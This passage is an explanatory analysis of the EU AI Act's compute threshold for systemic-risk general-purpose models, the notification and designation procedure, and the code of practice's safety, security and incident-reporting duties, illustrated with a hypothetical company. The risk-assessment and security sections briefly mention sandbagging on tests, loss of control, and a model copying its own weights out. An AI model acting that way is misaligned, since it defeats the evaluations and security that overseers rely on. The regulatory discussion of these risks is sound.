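Recital 111 describes training compute as one of the relevant approximations for a model's capabilities when the Act entered into force, and 10^25 as an initial threshold. The Commission says this much compute indicates a model that could significantly affect the EU market through its reach or potential harm. Neither explains why the figure is 10^25 rather than, say, 5 × 10^24.

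Lawmakers probably chose 10^25 FLOP because it was just below the compute used to train the leading models when the Parliament and the Council agreed on the Act in December 2023. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) also infer, in *Training Compute Thresholds*, another of the external studies for the Joint Research Centre, that lawmakers wanted to cover models as advanced as the best ones at the time. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra 5 × 10^25. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, set its threshold for reporting to the government at 10^26, which would have covered neither model.

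The leading models soon far exceeded the EU threshold. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, which the US company xAI released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train, or 46 times the threshold.

### How the Commission can change it

The Commission can change the figure by delegated act, which amends or adds non-essential parts of a law (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). Under Article 97, it must first consult experts from the member states. The Parliament and the Council then normally have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. If neither objects, the new figure takes effect without a new law.

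Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. It sets no deadline, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that it contains no formula for automatic adjustment. The Commission therefore has a lot of freedom to decide when the threshold is out of date.

The Commission had not changed the threshold by 27 July 2026, the date of the latest consolidated text. The internal document that Simmons & Simmons described gave 2026 as the tentative date for a delegated act on the threshold. But in April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. No draft with a new figure appears to have followed.

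Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year. They argue that the current threshold captures too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that a threshold works best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The study carries the Joint Research Centre's name but expressly does not represent the position of the centre or the Commission.

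Another suggestion is to link the threshold to the largest known training run, for example by setting it at a tenth of that run's compute. In mid-2025 the largest was Grok-3, which would have put the threshold at 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The US company's model, at 3.6 × 10^25, would have been just below that, and a fixed threshold of 10^26 would exclude it more clearly. Either change would remove the presumption, though the Commission could still designate the model. A new threshold would also affect companies that modify a systemic-risk model without knowing its original compute, because their fallback limit is one third of the threshold. At 10^26, that limit would rise from about 3.3 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

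Disagreement over the number reflects two different aims for the threshold. If it is meant to catch every model above a given level of danger, it has to fall over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capabilities from less compute. Catching only the leading models requires a rising threshold, because those models use more compute each year. The Act supports both aims to some extent. It defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which favours raising the figure, but Article 51(3) gives algorithmic improvements as a reason for change, which favours lowering it. Erben and colleagues add two reasons to raise the figure: society may learn to cope with a capability that was once risky, and regulators can assess only so many models.

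### How many models are above it

As of about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP of compute. Another 22 were probably below the threshold, but it could not rule them out. To find candidates, it searched recent releases from large developers, leaderboards and popular downloads. Where possible, it calculated compute from the number of parameters and tokens or from the hardware and training time. For many closed models, it had to estimate compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

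The estimates therefore vary in quality. Epoch AI rates nine of the 33 as high-precision and ten as speculative, and gives no compute figure for eight of those ten. Only two of the 25 models with a figure, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, reach 10^26, and the figure for Claude Opus 4 is speculative.

The list also does not show how many models are in the EU's stricter class. It includes Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training, and some models that may not be on the EU market. It counts OpenAI's o1 and o3 separately, although the Commission would treat them as one model if they came from the same pre-training run. Twelve developers made the 33 models, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic made 19 of them. The number of developers may matter more to the AI Office than the number of models, since one company's models are likely to share much of their risk management.

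Forecasts suggest that the number of models above either threshold will grow quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts how many models will exceed 10^25. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extrapolates trends in investment, hardware and the number of new models to estimate how many well-known models will exceed 10^26.

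| Estimate | Threshold (FLOP) | Date | Number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's count | 10^25 | About mid-2025 | 33, plus 22 uncertain |
| *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 103 to 306 |
| Epoch AI's median projection | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | About 30 (10 to 80 in its other scenarios) |
| Epoch AI's median projection | 10^26 | Start of 2030 | About 235 (61 to 528 in its other scenarios) |

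Raising the threshold once would thus give only temporary relief. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the compute used in the largest training runs grows 4.6-fold a year, so about 18 months of growth would offset a tenfold increase in the threshold.

### Whether compute is a good guide to risk

The main criticism of the threshold is that models trained with the same amount of compute can differ greatly in capability. DeepSeek-V3 was below the threshold although it was near the state of the art in 2025. Inflection-2, a 2023 model from Inflection AI, took about 10^25 FLOP to train, and Epoch AI treats it as one of the weaker models at that scale. If the threshold were the only test, the EU would supervise models like Inflection-2 more strictly than models like DeepSeek-V3.

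Distillation makes this worse, because the larger model's training compute does not count. Developers must count the compute used for reinforcement learning, including the compute for the answers that a model generates during this training, so reinforcement learning is less of a gap than critics sometimes suggest. But a given amount of compute may improve a model's coding or mathematics much more through reinforcement learning than through pre-training. Erben and colleagues think such methods have weakened the link between pre-training compute and capabilities.

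The threshold does not count compute used for inference, which is running a trained model. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared laws and orders with compute thresholds and found none that attached a duty to inference. Inference compute matters because many models give better answers if they can reason for longer or try a problem many times. The dense version of the US company's model uses about 8 × 10^11 FLOP to produce each token, so producing a million tokens for one difficult task would take about 8 × 10^17 FLOP. After about 45 trillion tokens, running the model would have used as much compute as training it.

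*Beyond Training* also cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to build a leading model while staying below a training threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a model into a larger one, or use unusually large amounts of inference. The EU's counting method already limits the first three because it includes the compute behind any weights a developer reuses, so inference remains the clearest gap.

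The best argument for a compute threshold is that regulators can use it before a model exists. A company has to plan its compute before training starts, whereas benchmark scores are available only after training and user numbers only after release. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argued that compute is also an indicator of a model's capabilities and risks. Compute is expensive too, so a threshold mostly affects companies that can afford the extra duties. In a later study with the same title, Erben and colleagues accept that compute is imperfect but consider it the best proxy available before deployment.

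Compute is harder to verify than to measure, however, because, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes, the figures come from the companies themselves. Erben and colleagues suggest asking companies for two separate calculations, one from the hardware and one from the model's size and data, and investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. This would expose only large discrepancies. Compute estimates based on benchmark scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so an outsider using them could not reliably tell a model at 6 × 10^24 FLOP from one just above the threshold. Records from cloud companies would be better evidence, but Erben and colleagues found it unclear whether the Act gives authorities access to them.

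Defenders of the threshold also point out that the Commission can designate models that the threshold misses. The criteria in Annex XIII answer much of the criticism in principle. Test results can reveal capabilities that came from distillation or reinforcement learning, and the Commission can consider what a model does with more time and better tools. This should work for a prominent model such as DeepSeek-V3, which the AI Office could hardly overlook. The Commission is less likely to catch a model that attracts little attention, because a provider whose model is below the 10^25 threshold does not have to notify anyone. The power to designate also does not cover dangerous models that are not general-purpose.

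The AI Office also has limited capacity. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026. A threshold of 10^26 would let them concentrate on fewer models, but it would also make designation more important. On Epoch AI's mid-2025 figures, 23 of the 25 models with a compute estimate would no longer have been presumed to pose a systemic risk, and the Commission would have had to examine and designate any it still considered a systemic risk.

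## Notifying the Commission and contesting the classification

A company whose model will pass 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission. In the notice, it can argue that the model does not belong in the stricter class. Article 52 governs both steps, and the Omnibus left it unchanged, as the consolidated text on the AI Act Service Desk shows.

A model enters the class either by law, if it meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a), or by a Commission decision, called a designation. The route affects when the stricter duties start and whether the provider can later ask for a reassessment.

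To put dates on the procedure, suppose that the US company finishes its compute estimate on 1 March 2027, shortly before the training run, and disputes the classification:

| Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday 1 March | The company learns that its run will pass the threshold |
| Monday 15 March | Last day for the notice; the training run starts |
| About 30 March | The run passes 10^25 FLOP |
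| Early May | The run ends |
| Tuesday 1 June | The Commission rejects the company's arguments |
| Wednesday 1 December | First day for requesting reassessment, if the June decision had been an Article 52(4) designation |

### When the company must notify

A provider must notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after its model meets the condition or it becomes known that the model will meet it. A company whose notice is ready on the third day should therefore not wait until the fourteenth to send it.

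According to the European Commission's guidelines, the duty to notify currently applies when a company passes 10^25 FLOP or when it modifies a systemic-risk model using enough compute to become the modified version's provider. A firm that used 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP to modify the US company's model would therefore have to send its own notice.

If a company estimates before the large pre-training run that training compute will exceed the threshold, the Commission expects notice at that point. A company with a lower estimate has to keep checking the total, even after launch. For instance, the mixture-of-experts version of the US company's model takes about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Later versions from the same pre-training run count as the same model, so another 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP would bring the total to the threshold. The company would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that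 the total would exceed the threshold.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) starts time limits under the AI Act on the working day after the event. In the example, that is Tuesday 2 March, so the fourteenth day is 15 March. Whether this rule covers Article 52 notices is debatable, because the regulation's stated subject is model evaluations and fines. For a company that learns on a Monday, the deadline is the same either way. If the company learned on Friday 5 March, the count under the regulation would start on Monday 8 March, and the deadline could fall a few days later. The cautious course would be to count from the Friday and notify by 19 March.

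Providers or their EU representatives send the notice through EU SEND, a secure platform, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The implementing regulation also requires a qualified electronic signature, the kind with the strongest legal status in the EU. Under the regulation, a document counts as received on the day the Commission acknowledges it. It does not count as received if the file doesn't open or the Commission cannot verify the signature, but the sender gets a chance to correct the problem. If these rules apply to notices, a notice uploaded on the evening of the last day could be late.

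### What the notice contains

The notice must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. For a model above the compute threshold, the Commission asks in particular for two things:

- the estimated compute in FLOP, to two significant figures
- a description of how the company made the estimate, including any approximations

The US company would report 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, plus any compute for private synthetic data, and explain that it used the guidelines' formula. If it accepted the classification, its notice would need nothing more. Notifying the Commission is therefore much less work than meeting the duties that follow.

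### Which arguments the Commission accepts

Under Article 52(2), a provider may include with its notice "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that, exceptionally, the model's specific characteristics mean it does not present systemic risks.

The more promising argument is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. The Act ties systemic risk to those capabilities, so a provider that proves this point has won. The Commission wants to see benchmark results or, for an unfinished model, forecasts. A company can make such forecasts through scaling analysis, which predicts a large model's performance from the results of smaller ones. The Commission also strongly advises providers to include anything else that bears on capabilities, such as:

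- the model's architecture and size
- the amount of training data and how the company selected and processed it
- the training techniques
- the kinds of input and output
- the tools the model is likely to use
- the length of text it can handle at once

The Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification and considers how far its compute exceeds the threshold. This helps the US company, because its model uses only about a thirteenth of the compute that Epoch AI estimated for Grok-3, which was released two years before the notice. The compute figure alone would not be enough, but the company would have a serious case if its forecasts also put the model well behind the leading models of March 2027 on a broad range of tests.

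A provider can also concede that its model has high-impact capabilities and argue that it still poses no systemic risk. The wording of Article 52(2) allows this argument, but the Commission does not accept existing or planned safeguards as grounds for exclusion.

The guidelines give no example of a successful argument of this second kind, and it is hard to think of one. The model would have to match the best models but be unable to cause large-scale harm even without safeguards. Having few customers in the EU would be a weak argument, because the number of customers depends on how the company sells the model rather than on the model itself, and it could change within weeks.

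In the guidelines, the Commission also sets a demanding standard for rebutting the presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities. It will look for arguments "manifestly calling into question" that presumption. The word "manifestly" does not appear in Article 52, which requires the arguments to be sufficiently substantiated. A provider whose arguments narrowly failed could therefore claim that the Commission's standard was stricter than the law's. The Commission could reply that Article 52(2) describes exclusion as exceptional, which suggests that lawmakers wanted a strict standard.

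When notification comes early, the company has to make its arguments before anyone can test the finished model. The European Commission says in its published answers that it may consider new information a provider sends after the notice, and that its decision may take account of uncertainty and set conditions for reassessing the model. The US company could therefore send forecasts in March and test results in May.

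Successful arguments may also become more common over time. If the threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP while the leading models use far more, more providers will be able to show that their models are well behind. The AI Office would then have to decide each case separately, although the Commission could settle the question for many models at once by raising the threshold.

### What happens while the Commission decides

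The stricter duties continue while the Commission considers the provider's arguments. Article 52 does not expressly address this, but the Commission takes the position in its guidelines that submitting arguments "does not suspend" the duties. The duties apply from the moment the model meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a).

With 20,000 chips, the US company's training run would pass 10^25 FLOP after about 15 days, at the end of March. If the company launched the model in the EU in mid-May, it would have to meet the duties for systemic-risk models from the first day, even though the Commission had not yet answered.

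The Commission is probably right that a model can count as having systemic risk before the Commission rejects the company's arguments. Article 51 classifies a model once it meets the condition, without waiting for a decision. The company could object that, under Article 52(3), a model "shall be considered" to have systemic risk when the Commission rejects the arguments, which might imply that it is not classified that way before then. But on that reading, any provider could postpone its duties by sending weak arguments.

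The Commission decides how long this period lasts, because neither Article 52 nor the guidelines set a deadline for its answer. The eleven weeks in the example are an assumption. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and let it respond. The provider also has a right to see its file, subject to confidentiality. Both rights come from Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Commission must give reasons for its decision, whether it accepts or rejects the arguments.

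The rejection on 1 June confirms a classification that already existed. If the company had launched in mid-May without meeting the stricter duties, hoping its challenge would succeed, it would have been in breach since the launch.

If the Commission had accepted the arguments instead, the model would have left the class on the day the company received the decision. In the Commission's view, the duties would still have applied for the period before that day. This is somewhat harsh on a provider whose model never had high-impact capabilities, because the Commission would have agreed that the presumption was wrong from the start.

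An acceptance may not be final either. The provider has to notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision will change substantially, or if it learns that important information was incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The Commission can then turn the acceptance into a rejection. Suppose the US company won acceptance because of its low forecasts, and further training then made the model much better at coding and research. The company would have to notify the Commission again, even if it sold the improved version under a new name. The Commission could also designate the model later under Annex XIII.

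### When the Commission designates a model

Article 52 contains two powers of designation, which are easy to confuse.

Under Article 52(1), the Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even if nobody has notified it of the model. In its guidelines, the Commission applies this power to providers that should have notified it but did not, and says it may also fine them. Recital 113 is broader because, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113* shows, it also covers cases where nobody previously knew that the model met the requirements. The Commission could therefore designate a model whose provider had honestly underestimated its compute. The stricter duties would apply to the provider from the date the model met the condition, which could be months before the decision.

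Article 52(4) allows the Commission to designate a model under the Annex XIII criteria. In these cases, the provider's duties start when the Commission informs it, which is fairer to a company that had no clear test to apply to its own model.

| How the model enters the class | When the stricter duties start | Can the provider request reassessment under Article 52(5)? |
|---|---|---|
| By law, under Article 51(1)(a) | When the model meets the condition | No |
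| Designation of a model nobody notified, under Article 52(1) | When the model met the condition, even if the decision comes later | No |
| Designation under Annex XIII, under Article 52(4) | When the Commission informs the provider | Yes, from six months after the decision |

Whether the Commission uses Article 52(1) or Article 52(4) could matter for a model below the threshold, such as the mixture-of-experts version. If the model's capabilities match those of the best models, it arguably entered the class by law, and the Commission could try to use Article 52(1) to backdate the provider's duties. But the Commission has told providers below the threshold that it does not expect a notice from them, so a backdated designation would be hard to defend, and Article 52(4) would be the natural choice.

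The guidelines describe the right to be heard only for cases where the Commission rejects a provider's arguments. Article 41 of the Charter covers any individual measure that would adversely affect a person, so the Commission should also hear a provider before designating its model.

### Who can ask for reassessment

Article 52(5) lets providers request reassessment only if the Commission designated their models under Article 52(4). The US company cannot use it after the rejection on 1 June, because its model was classified by law, not by a Commission designation. A provider that failed to notify cannot use it either.

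If the June decision had been an Article 52(4) designation, the company could have requested reassessment from 1 December 2027. It would have needed "objective, detailed and new reasons" that had arisen since the designation. New models that had clearly overtaken its own might qualify, as might a large fall in the number of business users, but an argument the company could have made before June would not. Under Article 52(5), the Commission must take the request into account but may decline to reassess the model. If it reassessed the model and kept the designation on 1 March 2028, the company could ask again from 1 September 2028.

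Because of this restriction, a designated model that falls behind its competitors has a formal way to leave the class, but a model that entered because of its compute does not. This is odd, since high-impact capabilities are defined relative to the best models. The provider of a model classified by compute could argue that the model left the class automatically once it stopped matching the best ones. Dropping the duties on that basis would be risky, however, because the guidelines provide for a comparison only at the time of notification.

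The Commission's rejection may include conditions for a new assessment. The US company can also send new evidence and ask the Commission to reconsider, though Article 52 does not oblige the Commission to do so. The company could instead challenge the rejection in court, or wait for the Commission to raise the threshold.

### Whether there is a public list

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and intellectual property. The article sets no date for the first version.

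The Commission does not appear to have published the list or designated any model under Article 52 as of early December 2026, sixteen months after the rules for model providers began to apply.

According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the AI Office has received information from providers of the most advanced models since 2025. Mätzler reports that when the office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about the stricter duties. The office is therefore already treating some models as members of the systemic-risk class, even though there is no list or designation. It can do this without a designation because the law itself puts those models in the class.

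Confidentiality may be one reason for the delay. Companies have to notify the Commission before training is complete, so an up-to-date list could reveal a model that its developer has not yet announced. That would justify leaving some entries out for a time, but it is a weaker reason for publishing nothing about models already on sale, since the Commission could name a model and its provider without disclosing how much compute it took to train.

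The gap matters most to companies that modify other companies' models. If a modifier does not know the original model's training compute, it becomes a provider when the compute it uses for the modification exceeds a fallback limit. This limit is a hundred times higher for systemic-risk models than for others. If the Spanish firm used 10^23 FLOP, which is between the two limits, to modify a model whose training compute it did not know, it would become a provider only if the original was not a systemic-risk model. Without a public list, it would have to rely on the original provider to tell it which limit applied.

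## Meeting the duties that follow

The invented US company must meet two sets of duties for its 400-billion-parameter model. Articles 53 and 54 of the AI Act apply to every provider of a general-purpose AI model, and Article 55 adds four duties for systemic-risk models. The Act states most of these duties in a sentence or two, and the code of practice details how a provider can meet them.

### What every provider must do

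The European Commission's *Article 53* page, which includes the July 2026 amendments, shows four main duties. A provider must:

- keep technical documentation of the model, covering its training, testing and evaluation results, for the authorities to request
- give companies that intend to build AI systems on the model the information they need to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties
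- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training, following the AI Office's template

Providers must also cooperate with the Commission and national authorities.

The **technical documentation** must cover at least the items in Annex XI, such as the model's architecture, training data, compute and energy use. If a company doesn't know how much energy training took, it can estimate the amount from the computing resources it used. Companies that sign the code commit to giving this estimate. If they lack critical information about their compute or hardware, they commit to recording what is missing instead.

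The **information for downstream providers** has its own minimum list, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Annex XII* page. The US company must make this information available even if no regulator asks for it. The Spanish firm building the recruitment tool will need it because the tool falls under the high-risk rules from December 2027. But the firm can't demand everything, because Article 53 protects trade secrets.

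The code's transparency chapter uses one form for both kinds of documentation. According to AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories commit to keeping the documentation up to date, providing the relevant parts, and ensuring its quality, integrity and security.

The **copyright policy** mainly concerns text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. EU law lets companies copy works for this purpose if they have lawful access to them and the rightsholder has not reserved its rights. Providers must use state-of-the-art technology to recognise and respect these reservations. Signatories to the code's copyright chapter commit not to bypass paywalls when they collect web content, and to follow machine-readable instructions not to crawl. They also commit to work to prevent infringing outputs and to give rightsholders a contact point for complaints.

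Under Recital 106, every provider on the EU market should comply wherever the copying takes place, so the US company should comply even if it trains its model in California. Because recitals are not binding, a court may have to decide how far the article reaches.

The **training summary** is the only one of the four duties that the code does not cover, so signing the code does not help a company meet it. In the AI Office's July 2025 template, companies list their main data sources, including the web domains from which they collected the most content. Rightsholders can tell from the summary whether a company probably used their sites, but not whether it used a particular book or photograph.

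Under Article 54, a company based outside the EU must appoint an **authorised representative** in the EU, by written mandate, before it places its model on the market. The representative checks that the technical documentation exists and that the provider has met its duties. It keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years and answers the AI Office's requests. If it has reason to think that the provider is breaking the rules, it must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why. Because the representative has to check compliance, the US company should expect it to ask for evidence.

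### What open-source release changes

An open-source release exempts a provider from some of these duties, but only if the model does not have systemic risk.

| Duty | Open-source model without systemic risk | Open-source systemic-risk model |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Exempt | Applies |
| Information for downstream providers | Exempt | Applies |
| EU representative | Exempt | Applies |
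| Copyright policy | Applies | Applies |
| Training summary | Applies | Applies |
| Cooperation with authorities | Applies | Applies |
| Article 55 duties | Do not apply | Apply |

The European Commission says the copyright and summary duties remain because publishing a model does not necessarily reveal what data the company used or how it complied with copyright law.

To qualify for the exemption, a provider must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use. It must also release the model free of charge, under a licence that allows anyone to access, use, modify and distribute it. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use or requires large users to get separate permission, so some models that their developers call "open" are not exempt.

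If the US company released its mixture-of-experts version under a qualifying licence, it would not need an EU representative or have to write the two sets of documentation, unless the Commission designated the model as having systemic risk. The dense version is presumed to have systemic risk, so it would not be exempt. The exemption can make compliance harder for downstream providers. If the Spanish firm built its recruitment tool on the exempt model, it would still have to meet the high-risk rules, but it could rely only on what the US company had chosen to publish.

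### What Article 55 adds

The provider of a systemic-risk model must also:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including their sources
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, and where appropriate to national authorities, without undue delay
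- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity

Article 55 does not define an acceptable level of risk, list the tests to run or give a deadline in days for reporting an incident. The code's safety and security chapter fills these gaps with ten commitments. The Future of Life Institute reproduces the article's full wording in *Article 55* and the commitments in *Safety & Security Chapter*, which also includes a statement from the independent experts who chaired the drafting.

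The chapter is demanding partly because the chairs wrote it on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it. Signatories often have to use methods that are at least "state of the art", which the glossary defines as going beyond best practice. Small companies have lighter duties and can, for example, submit less detailed reports, but the US company, with €2 billion in turnover, would not qualify.

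### From a list of risks to a decision

A signatory starts by writing a safety and security framework, which describes how it assesses and reduces systemic risk across its models. It must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model, and at least two weeks before launch. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

Before launch, the company has to go through a full risk assessment. It begins by identifying the risks, which must always include four that the code specifies:

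- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks:** the model could make it much easier to develop or use such weapons, or make an attack more harmful.
- **Loss of control:** people could lose the ability to direct, change or shut down the model reliably.
- **Cyber offence:** the model could enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.
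- **Harmful manipulation:** the model could help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

The company must also consider other risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. The code's examples include major accidents, threats to democratic processes and the concentration of power. These count as systemic only if they meet the Act's definition, so the company may conclude that some do not apply to its model, but it can't conclude this about the four specified risks.

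For each risk, the company develops scenarios of how the harm could happen. It then gathers outside information, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a category such as "moderate". The testers must try to bring out the model's full abilities, using at least the skill and resources of the people who might misuse it. They must also guard against "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse than it could because it detects a test.

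The company compares the results with its own acceptance criteria. For the four specified risks, these must include measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, with at least one that the model has not reached. For cyber offence, the US company might set one tier at finding known flaws in small programs and a higher one at breaking into a well-defended corporate network without human help. Its framework would describe the safeguards it needs at each tier and estimate when one of its models will reach the next.

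The comparison must include a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities and users can get around safeguards. If the risks are not acceptable, the company must not proceed. It has to add safeguards and assess the risks again, and if necessary restrict the model, withhold it or withdraw it from the market.

Under this procedure, each company sets its own risk tiers and decides what is acceptable, so there is no external limit on risk. The code requires a written justification, which the AI Office can question, but two companies could test equally dangerous models and reach different decisions while both following the code. A common limit would be fairer and easier to enforce, but it would require regulators to agree on measurements that are still unreliable, so the code's approach is understandable for a first version.

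Open release makes the decision harder. The model's safeguards must withstand attempts to remove them, including by further training, and the company must take its release strategy into account. Once it has published the weights, it can't monitor every user or recall every copy, so it may have to show that the model is acceptably safe even without its safeguards.

### The model report and outside evaluators

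The company justifies the launch in a model report, which the AI Office must receive by the time the model goes on the market. In it, the company explains why the risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make them unacceptable. The report includes all relevant test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It also contains the model's system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation) and the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months. The company may redact the report only where national security law requires it.

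The AI Office does not need to approve the report, so a company can launch after sending it, without waiting for a reply. A signatory acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it promptly sends an interim version with its reasons for proceeding.

The code also requires independent outside evaluators to test the model before launch. One of the two exceptions covers a company that searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found no one qualified. That company must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

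The other is that the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been through the process or was on the market before the code appeared. The new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences that do not materially increase the risk. The company must also know the reference model well enough to make the comparison, and it normally knows only its own models that well. The US company might have to go through the full process for this model and could then use it as the reference for later, similar ones.

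Evaluators must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. This is difficult in a small field where developers often pay for tests. The AI Office is developing a scoring system for evaluators' qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Experts from 19 organisations discussed it at a workshop in July 2026, and some suggested changes to the criteria for financial and management independence. The office published its views in October but said they might change, so a provider choosing an evaluator now can't be sure the office will accept its choice.

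After launch, the company must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. If the evaluators follow certain rules, the company may not retaliate against them for publishing what they find. It can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

The main dates for the US company, if it signed the code and launched on 15 June 2027, would be:

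| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 15 March 2027 | The company notifies the Commission and starts training |
| 12 April 2027 | Last day to approve the framework |
| 19 April 2027 | Last day to send the framework to the AI Office, if the company approved it on 12 April |
| About 7 May 2027 | The training run ends |
| 15 June 2027 | Launch; the model report is due |
| 15 December 2027 | An updated model report is due |
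| 15 June 2028 | Last day to assess whether the framework is still adequate and whether the company has followed it |

A mid-May launch would be hard to reconcile with the code. The chapter describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, and a company that launched a week after the training run ended could not test the finished model for that long. It could test earlier versions during the run, but those might lack some of the final model's abilities.

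The December update is required only if the model is still among the company's most capable ones on the market. The company can skip the update if the model has not changed or if the company will launch a more capable one within a month.

### Security

The code requires companies to decide which attackers they want to keep out. These must include at least insiders and capable non-state groups, which the glossary describes as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. "Insiders" covers AI models as well as employees, because a model might try to copy its own weights out of the company's systems. The code also requires protection against "other expected threat actors", which for a leading model could include hostile states, although the minimum does not name them.

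The security measures include an inventory of every device that stores the weights, strong encryption, background checks and isolated environments for running models. A company can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and can phase in the measures as the model's capabilities grow.

A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download, on the reasoning that a thief would gain little by stealing it. The US company's model might qualify if it had fallen behind the best open models by the time of launch. But Article 55 contains no such exemption, so the company would still need "adequate" security and would have to work out for itself what that meant.

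### Who is responsible inside the company

The AI Act does not prescribe how companies should organise themselves internally, according to the European Commission's published answers, but Commitment 8 of the code does. The Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets this commitment and recommends first steps for providers. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, which divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts, because that measure most needs clarification. It also compares the commitment's measures with practice in other safety-critical industries and offers a checklist.

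The code describes one arrangement that it presumes to be sufficient. At the US company, it could look like this:

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company manages systemic risk | A risk committee of the board |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | The heads of research and product |
| Support and monitoring | Helping to manage the risks, checking how well this works and conducting risk assessments | A chief risk officer |
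| Assurance | Telling the board whether the measures are adequate | The head of internal audit, with outside auditors where appropriate |

The chief risk officer must not also run research or product development. The heads of research and product are responsible for the risks because their decisions create them, while the risk officer and the auditor have less to lose from a delayed launch. If the head of research were also the risk officer, the same person would choose the launch date and judge whether the model was ready.

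The company can arrange things differently if the result suits its structure, but it must describe the allocation in its framework. Under the other two measures, the board has to check whether these people have enough staff, money, information and computing power, and the company has to promote a healthy risk culture. Signs of this include staff saying in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against employees who report systemic risks to the authorities.

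### Reporting serious incidents

The Commission borrows most of its definition of a serious incident from the rules for AI systems. An incident is serious if a model directly or indirectly leads to a death, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to health, property or the environment. The Commission adds serious cybersecurity breaches that affect the model or its infrastructure.

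The code's deadlines depend on the kind of harm:

| What the model was involved in | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights rules | 15 days |

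The time limit starts when the company learns that its model was involved, which may be weeks after the incident. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. To avoid missing incidents, signatories have to check sources beyond their own logs, such as media reports and incident databases, and tell users and downstream companies how to report problems.

Suppose the US company discovers on 6 September 2027 that someone has stolen its model's weights. Its first report is due by 11 September. The report must describe what the company knows about the harm, the chain of events and its own response, but the root cause analysis can come later. If the company reports on the last day, an update is due by 9 October. If it resolves the incident on 1 November, the final report is due by 31 December. The company must keep the records for at least five years. The Commission has published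 a reporting template, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

The code sets these deadlines, while Article 55 requires only that a provider report "without undue delay". A company that has not signed the code could argue that six days was fast enough to report a complicated theft, but the Commission would probably compare that with the five days that signatories accept.

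### Whether to sign

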